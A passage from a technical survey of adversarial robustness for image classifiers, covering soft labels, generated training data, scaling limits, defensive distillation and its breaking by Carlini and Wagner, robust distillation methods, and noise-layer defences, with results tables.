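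The simplest remedy is early stopping, as for catastrophic overfitting. Other methods average the weights over time or replace the fixed labels with softer ones, so that the network has less reason to memorise. Lee and colleagues soften each label according to the difficulty of its image. If $s_i$ is the difficulty, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the target probability for the correct class is

$$q_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)s_i$$

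and the other classes share the rest equally. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and ten classes, the easiest image keeps a target of 100%, while the hardest has 70% for its own class and 3.3% for each of the others.

On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Softening every label by the same average amount gave only 52.0%, so matching the softening to the difficulty helped. In a separate comparison, three earlier remedies reached 52.8% to 53.5%, and the new method combined with averaged weights reached 55.9%.

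These figures come from an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack than PGD. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the method seemed to raise robust accuracy from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD, but under the stronger attack the rise was only from 35.2% to 42.0%. Softer labels probably made the gradients less useful to PGD, which would account for much of the apparent gain under that attack.

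### Why generated images help

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a large network can memorise them all. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues took an existing diffusion model that had learned from these images and used it to generate up to 50 million more, each for a chosen class. The results below all use adversarial training at 8/255:

| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
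|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Data does not account for the whole improvement, because the networks and training times also differ. The second and third rows use the same network, but the one in the third row was trained for six times as many epochs.

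The generated images help even though the diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs. The model learned which variations of those photographs are plausible, and the classifier can train on millions of these variations without repeating any of them often enough to memorise it. In the example with 3,072 colour values, more training data helped because the errors in the weights averaged out, and the same should happen here.

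Image quality also matters. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks on generated images at seven quality levels. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. Better images gave a lower loss for the same amount of computation and increased the benefit of adding more. One network trained entirely on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy, so real photographs are not essential at this stage.

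*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) suggests that quality may not be the main reason. Generated images tend to be easier to classify than real ones, and networks trained on them seem to rely on fewer internal features. This would fit the results on hard images, because a generated dataset with fewer hard images would give the network less to memorise.

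### How far more data and computation can go

Bartoldson and colleagues used 233 combinations of network and dataset to estimate how the loss depends on the number of weights $N$ and training images $D$:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B'}{D^\beta} + E'$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. $B'$ and $E'$ also depend on the quality of the generated images.

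The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. With good images, ten times the computation should go into a network about 3.0 times as large and a dataset about 3.3 times as large. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large. With the same computation as the 70.7% network above, Bartoldson and colleagues trained one with less than a third as many weights on more images, and it reached 71.6%. Their largest network, trained on 300 million different generated images, set the current record of 73.71%.

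The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. The exact figures are uncertain because they assume today's training methods and network designs and extrapolate far beyond the record network, which used a little over $10^{21}$ operations. Still, they make it unlikely that scale alone will solve the problem.

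To find out why accuracy might level off, three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the team's best network. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like an object from another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

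If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the study had only three human participants, who also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before the attack. Invalid images explain only part of the network's errors. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, compared with 96.5% for people.

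### Learning from a diffusion model's internal values

Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model a second time, as a guide for the classifier. When a diffusion model removes noise from an image, its internal values encode the image's content. For each training image, their method compares these values with the classifier's own internal values on the attacked version, and adds a penalty when the two differ:

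$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sim}\left(g(h_{\text{classifier}}(x+\delta)),\; h_{\text{diffusion}}(x_t)\right)$$

$L_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $x_t$ is the image with a little noise added, sim is cosine similarity, and $g$ is a small network that maps between the two sets of values. The diffusion model stays fixed and is not needed at test time.

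| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, without and with guidance | Robust accuracy, without and with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 94.4% → 95.1% | 71.3% → 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 68.5% → 70.0% | 36.5% → 37.4% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 74.4% → 76.3% | 54.3% → 56.4% |

Clean and robust accuracy both improved in every case, which is more evidence that part of the trade-off is avoidable. But the gains in robustness are small. With one million generated images, guidance raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.4% to 64.1%, while doubling the training time without guidance gave 64.0%. Longer training did not match the gain in clean accuracy, reaching 91.4% compared with 92.3% for guidance.

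The benefit of the guidance seems to depend on how the diffusion model was trained. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy was 62.6%, lower than with no guidance.

### Larger changes and other norms

All these figures are for attacks within the budget used for training. A larger budget can make previously useful features harmful. For example, a colour value that differs from the midpoint by 0.05 on average is still useful when an attacker can change it by 8/255 (0.031), but an attacker who can change it by 16/255 (0.063) can reverse that difference. Training at the larger budget would discard the feature and lose its contribution to clean accuracy.

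*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that networks trained at a small perturbation budget failed against stronger attacks, while those trained at a large one lost accuracy on clean and slightly altered images. The usual solution is to train a separate model for each budget. Failure against stronger attacks is less severe if the attacker cannot see the weights. In *RobustBlack* (2024), adversarially trained models did not collapse under black-box attacks even at much larger budgets, and only one attack succeeded more than 30% of the time.

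A change of norm causes similar problems. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 can change 25 colour values by 0.1 each, more than three times the $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Training within that limit never shows the network such a concentrated change. Huang and colleagues tested several networks that had trained only against $L_\infty$ attacks:

| Network | $L_\infty$ accuracy | $L_2$ accuracy |
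|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255 and 0.5), WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10, the same network with a modified design | 71.1% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 with guidance | 72.0% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet (4/255 and 2.0), ConvNeXt-B with guidance | 56.4% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 with guidance | 55.5% | 55.8% |

Some protection carries over to attacks in a different norm, but less than training for that norm would give. The 20 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench's $L_2$ category average 76.4% robust accuracy, although some date from 2019, and the best reaches 87.3% (another MeanSparse result that may be too high). The $L_\infty$ score is a poor guide to the $L_2$ score. The modified WideResNet gained slightly under $L_\infty$ attacks but lost a point under $L_2$ attacks, and the ImageNet network with the higher $L_\infty$ accuracy was eight points worse under $L_2$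 attacks.

### Rotations, colours and patches

Many changes that people hardly notice are very large by these measures. Shifting an image with a sharp black and white edge by one pixel changes values along the edge by the full range from 0 to 1, about 32 times the usual $L_\infty$ budget. Rotations and small distortions have the same effect. In DiffPure's tests, a network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks was only 4.8% accurate when the attacker slightly distorted the image.

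A patch attack replaces only a small area of an image, but with any pattern the attacker likes, so a limit of 8/255 per colour value does not cover it. The attack can work in the physical world, because someone can print the patch and put it on an object. Li and colleagues describe patches that hide objects from detection systems.

Developers can add other attacks to the training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes methods that train on $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks together, but the developer must know every kind of attack in advance. Specialised defences also exist for patches, rotations and partly hidden objects. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), these defences generally exploit the properties of one kind of change and do not provide a method that works for others.

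### Large image encoders

Large pretrained encoders might be expected to cope better with unfamiliar changes, because they have seen far more images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 36 models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Most had no adversarial training. The tests included geometric masks laid over the picture, random colour changes, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of familiar objects. The average attack success rate, in per cent, followed

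$$\text{success rate} = 55.5 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

This gives an attack success rate of about 36% for the smallest dataset and 23% for the largest, a small drop for 18,000 times as much data. Ten times as many weights lowered the success rate by 13.4 points, though larger models also tended to have more data, so the two estimates partly measure the same effect. Careful data selection seemed to matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and models with about 155 times as much training data came close but did not beat it. None of these attacks used gradients, so the results do not show how well the models would withstand PGD.

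Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned already trained ResNet-50 networks on a mixture of ordinary and masked images. The networks then handled masks of new shapes, but not masks in new colours. Even for plainly visible changes, fine-tuning protected only against variations close to those in training.

Fine-tuning on PGD examples can make a large encoder robust to perturbations up to a fixed size. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 version of DINOv3 on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The model reached 73.8% clean and 51.6% robust accuracy, and adding four million generated images to the training data raised these to 74.7% and 54.9%.

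CLIP-type encoders need a different loss, because they produce embeddings and have no fixed list of classes. FARE, one of the hardened versions of CLIP that Malik tested, fine-tunes a copy $\phi$ of the original encoder $\phi_0$ by minimising

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2$$

In FARE, the attacker alters an image to move its embedding as far as possible from the original CLIP encoder's embedding of the clean image, and training teaches the new encoder to keep the two close. This requires no labels, and the new encoder can replace the old one in an existing vision-language model because its embeddings of ordinary images stay similar. Li and colleagues point out that every system built on a shared encoder inherits its weaknesses, so hardening the encoder could protect many systems at once. But in Malik's tests, FARE was only modestly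 better than the original CLIP.

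## Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation also acts during training, but the developer does not need to generate adversarial examples. The classifier learns from another network's probabilities instead of the usual labels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that it stopped almost every attack they tried. New attacks broke it the following year. Later methods that distil from an adversarially trained network have a similar name but work for a different reason.

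### Ordinary distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it to compress large networks so that they could run on devices with little computing power, such as phones.

An ordinary training label, or hard label, names only the correct class. The teacher's probabilities, used as soft labels, carry more information. If the teacher gives a badly written 7 a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1, the student also learns that this 7 resembles a 1.

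A well-trained teacher often gives almost all the probability to one class, which leaves little extra for the student to learn. Distillation therefore divides the logits $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary softmax has a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, as in this example with logits of 4, 1 and 0:

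| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| 20 | 37.3% | 32.1% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 34.1% | 33.1% | 32.8% |

The order of the classes stays the same, so changing the temperature of a finished network never changes its decision.

### The defensive version

Papernot and colleagues wanted robustness and not compression, so they gave both networks the same design. Their method has four steps:

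1. Train a teacher on the hard labels, using softmax at temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at temperature $T$ and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

They expected soft labels to keep the network from becoming overconfident about images that resemble several classes. They also expected a high temperature to make the network's output less sensitive to each pixel. The gradient of the probability $p_i$ with respect to the image is

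$$\nabla_x p_i = \frac{p_i}{T}\left(\nabla_x z_i - \sum_l p_l \nabla_x z_l\right)$$

Papernot and colleagues argued that, for fixed logits, raising $T$ makes every entry of this gradient smaller. They believed the weights would keep the gradient small after the temperature returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed more analysis.

The argument about fixed logits holds only when $T$ is large compared with the gaps between them. A confident softmax is already flat, so raising the temperature moderately makes it steeper. With two classes and a gap of 5, the slope of the probability with respect to the gap is 0.0066 at $T = 1$, 0.039 at $T = 5$ and 0.012 at $T = 20$. The slope falls below its value at $T = 1$ only at higher temperatures, and is 0.0025 at $T = 100$.

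### The original results

Papernot and colleagues trained one nine-layer network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. They attacked both with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few input values by a large amount. At each step it looks for the values that would most help the attacker's target class at the expense of the others. It gives up after changing 112 values. For each dataset they took 100 test images and tried to turn each into all nine other classes, which gave 900 attempts:

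| Temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. On MNIST, the average share of pixels that the attack had to change rose from 1.55% to about 14%. That is roughly 110 of the 784 pixels, just under the 112 at which the attack stops, so the increase may largely reflect that limit.

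Papernot and colleagues also tried simpler soft labels, with fixed targets of 90% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time on MNIST. They concluded that the protection came from the information about class similarities in the teacher's probabilities.

They warned that other attacks might work better but did not expect an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker could benefit from knowing about the defence.

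### Why the gradients vanished

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that training at temperature $T$ makes the logits about $T$ times larger. Suppose there are two classes and training pushes the teacher to give the correct one a probability of 99%. At a temperature of 1, this takes a gap of 4.6 between the logits. At a temperature of 100, softmax divides the gap by 100, so the teacher needs a gap of 460. The distilled network must match the same probabilities at the same temperature, so its logits grow too. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

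When the temperature returns to 1, softmax no longer shrinks these logits. With two classes and a gap of $g$, the slope of the probability is

$$\frac{dp}{dg} = \frac{e^{-g}}{(1+e^{-g})^2}$$

A gap of 5 gives a slope of about 0.0066, while a gap of 500 gives about $10^{-217}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot store a positive number smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer records a gradient of zero.

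Larger logits hide the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, so much of the apparent protection from defensive distillation was gradient masking. AutoAttack's DLR loss corrects this problem.

Papernot and colleagues' own measurements fit this explanation. They computed the average gradient size for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The number of images for which it was below $10^{-40}$ rose from eight without distillation to 7,908 at $T = 100$. They interpreted this as a sign of a smoother model, but values that small are at the edge of what their 32-bit software could represent.

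The distilled network was also extremely confident. At $T = 20$, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.39%, and its average confidence was 81.06% with misclassified images counted as zero. Its average confidence on the images it classified correctly was therefore 99.6%.

The size of the logits may also explain why the fixed soft labels failed to stop JSMA. Targets of 90% and 1% require a gap of only 4.5 between the logits, which leaves the attacker a usable gradient.

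An attacker can undo the masking by dividing the distilled network's logits by $T$ before softmax. A gap of 500 becomes 5 again, and the slope returns to 0.0066. The division also divides the gradient by 100, but distillation gave each pixel about 100 times as much influence on the logits, so the two effects cancel.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

JSMA can work from either probabilities or logits, and both versions fail on a distilled network. The probability version fails because its gradients are zero. The logit version has useful gradients but gives equal weight to changes in every logit. Suppose changing two pixels would raise the target's logit by 10 and another class's logit from −40 to −20. The other class's logit is still far too low for the network to predict that class, but the attack may avoid those pixels because the total of the non-target logits rises. Distillation makes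 such irrelevant changes about $T$ times larger.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ and using the resulting probabilities, which very unlikely classes barely affect. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. On MNIST with $T = 100$, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on a network trained without distillation. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the difference does not show that distillation made the network weaker.

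In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also from 2016, Carlini and Wagner tested the defence with their new attacks for three norms. The loss in these attacks uses logits directly, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. All three succeeded on every image tested. The average size of the perturbation, for a randomly chosen target class and $T = 100$, was:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
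|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances to adversarial examples rose by about 80%. Still, the average $L_\infty$ distance of 0.023 is within the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

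They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. Temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average $L_2$ distance between inputs and their adversarial examples. In the original tests, JSMA's success rate had fallen from 91% to under 1% over the same range. A higher temperature made JSMA fail without moving adversarial examples further from the inputs.

A second approach needed no gradients from the defended network. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and required the wrong class's logit to exceed all others by a set margin. With a margin of about 40, all of the examples also fooled the distilled network. A margin of about 20 was enough for a second ordinary network, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

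### The designers' response

In July 2016, the month of Carlini and Wagner's first paper, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM, the only attack they tested. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% without distillation to less than 1.5% at $T = 100$.

This is weak evidence of robustness. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves an image unchanged when the gradient vanishes. The network's ordinary errors could then account for most of the remaining successes. Vanishing gradients may not be the whole explanation, however, because FGSM still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

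Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that the original defence masked gradients and that adversarial examples could transfer to it. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an outlier class for suspicious inputs:

1. Train a first network on the hard labels.
2. Run each training image through it 20 times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time. Measure how much the logits vary, and call this uncertainty $\sigma(x)$.
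3. Split the image's new label between its correct class and the outlier class:

$$k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - k_{\text{outlier}}$$

4. Train a second network on the new labels, with an extra penalty intended to help against very small perturbations.

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest uncertainty of any training image. Papernot and McDaniel set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so an image with half the maximum uncertainty has a label of 55% for its correct class and 45% for the outlier class.

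This version was tested only on MNIST. Clean accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and the defended network wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary images as outliers. It correctly classified or flagged a large share of adversarial examples made with JSMA and a variant of FGSM, as long as the perturbation's $L_2$ norm was below 4. The Carlini-Wagner attack could still evade it at some settings.

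Adversarial examples made on other networks succeeded about as often as those made with white-box attacks, which Papernot and McDaniel took as a sign that the defence masked gradients less. But they used only existing attacks and described the evaluation as preliminary.

### Distilling from a robust teacher

A student distilled from a robust teacher may learn some of its robustness. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* as a way to make small robust networks. Their student, MobileNetV2, has about 5% as many weights as their largest teacher and needs about 1.4% as much computation per image.

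They first used ordinary distillation, in which the student sees only clean images. They then developed ARD, short for adversarially robust distillation, which attacks the student during training. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{student}}(x+\delta),\; p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\right) + (1-\alpha)\, L\left(p_{\text{student}}(x), y\right)\right]$$

where KL is the divergence used in TRADES and all the probabilities are at temperature $T$. For each image, PGD finds a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the student's loss. The student must then answer on the attacked image as the teacher does on the clean one. The factor $T^2$ offsets the shrinking of gradients at high temperatures. Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the second term.

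The results below are for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, under 20 steps of PGD:

| Teacher (its robust accuracy) | How the student trains | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PGD adversarial training | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 (0%) | Clean images only | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 (0%) | ARD | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| Robust ResNet-18 (44.5%) | Clean images only | 76.9% | 38.2% |
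| Robust ResNet-18 (44.5%) | ARD | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| Robust WideResNet (56.6%) | Clean images only | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| Robust WideResNet (56.6%) | ARD | 82.6% | 50.4% |

The second row shows that distillation achieves little without a robust teacher. The student learned at a temperature of 30, but its teacher was an ordinary network, so matching that teacher should not have made the student's logits much larger. PGD therefore had usable gradients and fooled the student on every image.

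Robustness learned from clean images alone is fragile. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the hard labels 5% of the weight in the loss, the robust accuracy of the student distilled from the robust ResNet-18 fell from 38.2% to 9.7%. The WideResNet was a more robust teacher than the ResNet-18, but its student retained less of that robustness when distilled on clean images.

ARD avoids these problems because it is a form of adversarial training with better labels. It also takes as long as adversarial training, about 41 hours on one graphics processor, compared with five for distillation on clean images. A faster version based on "free" adversarial training took five hours but reached only 37.1% robust accuracy.

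### Recent methods and their gains

Later methods mostly change which images the student trains on and which of the teacher's outputs it learns to match. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) introduced RSLAD, which also uses the teacher's probabilities when generating the adversarial examples. AdaAD (2023) searches for perturbed images on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ most.

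Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, proposed CGARD, which searches for two altered versions of each training image at once. The first is meant to mislead the student. The second must leave the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it is on the original image. The search maximises the difference between the student's output on the first version and the teacher's output on the second. The student is then trained to match its output on the first version to the teacher's outputs on both.

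They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. The teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 with 54.33% robust accuracy, trained with an improved form of adversarial training called squeeze training:

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no teacher | 82.50% | 48.04% | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 83.43% | 50.01% | 80.05% | 47.12% |
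| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% | 81.80% | 48.67% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 83.11% | 50.28% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 83.86% | 49.95% |
| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% | 82.19% | 50.86% |

CGARD is 4.4 points more robust than PGD training on ResNet-18. But squeeze training without a teacher accounts for about two of those points, so the benefit of distillation itself is closer to 2.5 points. CGARD's lead over AdaAD is only 0.44 points, and its clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower. Li and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, so such a small lead could be due to chance.

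Goldblum and colleagues had earlier found that ARD could make a student more robust than its teacher, even when both were ResNet-18 networks. The student had 51.2% accuracy under PGD and the teacher 44.5%. In Li and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training reached 51.5% under a similar attack, so Goldblum's teacher may simply have been poorly trained.

In the same group's *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the student learns from the teacher, then its predictions help to refine the teacher, which trains the student further. Because the student makes more mistakes than the teacher, the method adjusts each image slightly to make the student's prediction more accurate before using it to refine the teacher. CARD improved robustness in most of the settings tested.

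### Why stronger teachers can give weaker students

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 using RSLAD and publicly available teachers. The last column gives the drop in the student's accuracy under PGD from its best point in training to the end:

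| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Drop by the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |

The first teacher holds the CIFAR-10 record, but its student was eight points less robust than the student of the weakest teacher. The size gap between teacher and student does not explain this, because the Gowal teacher is smaller than the Rebuffi one. The two worst teachers were much more confident on adversarial examples made to fool the student, and their students showed robust overfitting.

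*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traced the problem to training images that the student is too small to learn robustly. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods and ten random seeds, and all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, the number was 1,559.

The training loss explains why a confident teacher causes problems on these images. Its gradient with respect to each of the student's logits is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the student gives the correct class 20% and the teacher gives it 99%, the gap of 79 points produces a large gradient. The student cannot use the features that the teacher relies on, so it reduces the gap by memorising accidental details of the image. If the teacher gives the class only 25%, the gap is 5 points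 and the gradient is small. Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network.

They then compared two teachers across five distillation methods and found that the choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice of method. Students averaged 40.68% under AutoAttack with the teacher that was confident on the difficult images, and 50.59% with the uncertain one.

Those two teachers also differ in other ways, but in their earlier paper Lee and Chung changed only the confidence, by mixing the true labels into the Rebuffi teacher's answers. As the share of true labels grew, the student's predictions under attack became less stable and the student overfitted more. This agrees with the finding in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that softer labels for difficult images reduce robust overfitting.

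Lee and Chung recommend choosing a teacher by training one ordinary robust network with the student's architecture, collecting the training images it gets wrong, and picking the teacher that is least certain about those images. Across many public models, the teacher's uncertainty on these images predicted the student's robustness well, whereas the teacher's own robust accuracy was negatively correlated with the student's robustness.

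### Distillation with a guarantee

All these robust accuracies are upper bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) instead uses a teacher to train a student whose robustness a program can prove for individual images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, the results were:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Provably robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
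| Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The proof covers almost every image that the student classified correctly under AutoAttack, so a better attack could lower its robust accuracy by at most 3.3 points. The student's clean accuracy is 9.5 points below the teacher's, and the gap grows to almost 20 points at the usual budget of 8/255.

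## Layers that add noise inside the network

A noise layer adds fresh random numbers to the values that pass through it every time the network runs. Random resizing and padding changes only the image, but developers can put noise layers anywhere in the network. If $v$ is the list of values entering the layer, its output is

$$\tilde v = v + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

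where each entry of $\epsilon$ is a separate draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The same image therefore produces slightly different logits on every run. The layer does not block the gradient, because a small change in $v$ changes $\tilde v$ by the same amount. But later layers receive different values each time, so the attacker's gradient also varies. Some methods add the noise to the network's weights instead.

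### Noise in a finished network

The easiest option is to add noise to a trained classifier at test time. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a convolutional network. Adding noise before every convolutional layer reduced accuracy without any attack from about 92% to about 20%. The network had been trained without noise, and each noise layer adds to the disturbance from the ones before it.

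Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, added noise to the weights of a network that was already trained. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the network to random guessing, while 0.01 hardly affected clean accuracy but gave no robustness. A network trained with the noise could tolerate 0.07 and became more robust, but lost some clean accuracy.

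Noise on the image alone does less damage. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) tested a trained ImageNet classifier with noise in the image, in the weights or in both, and tried an ensemble of randomly altered copies. Noise in the image worked best. However, they made the adversarial examples on the undefended network, so the attacks did not account for the noise. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Dziedzic and Krishnan found that random noise, compression and rounding each restored accuracy from 0% to about 85%. An attacker who knew about the noise could reduce it to 0% again with unlimited steps.

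### Random Self-Ensemble

Liu and colleagues therefore trained the network with the noise switched on. Their method, Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), puts a noise layer before every convolutional layer and works as follows:

1. For each training batch, draw new noise in every noise layer.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient through the noisy network, and update the weights.
3. At test time, run the image through the network several times, with new noise each time.
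4. Add up the class probabilities and choose the class with the highest total.

For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before the others, with colour values from 0 to 1. The noise on the image is more than six times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Liu and colleagues averaged 50 passes in their main tests, but clean accuracy stopped improving after about ten.

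Training uses one random draw of the noise at a time, while the finished classifier averages its predictions over many draws. Liu and colleagues justify this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average loss over the draws is never lower than the loss of the averaged prediction. If two draws give the correct class probabilities of 90% and 30%, their average loss is 0.65, but the averaged probability of 60% has a loss of only 0.51. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on the finished classifier's loss.

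They also argue that training with noise makes the network less sensitive to its input. For small noise, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[L(v+\epsilon)\right] \approx L(v) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\nabla^2 L(v)\right)$$

The gradient term averages to zero because the noise does. The remaining term adds up the second derivatives of the loss, which measure how sharply it curves. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss is convex and treat this term as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. A network with a small Lipschitz constant is harder to fool with a small perturbation.

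The last step is loose, because curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes, not how large it is. For a linear classifier with two classes, there is a real connection. The extra term is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2$$

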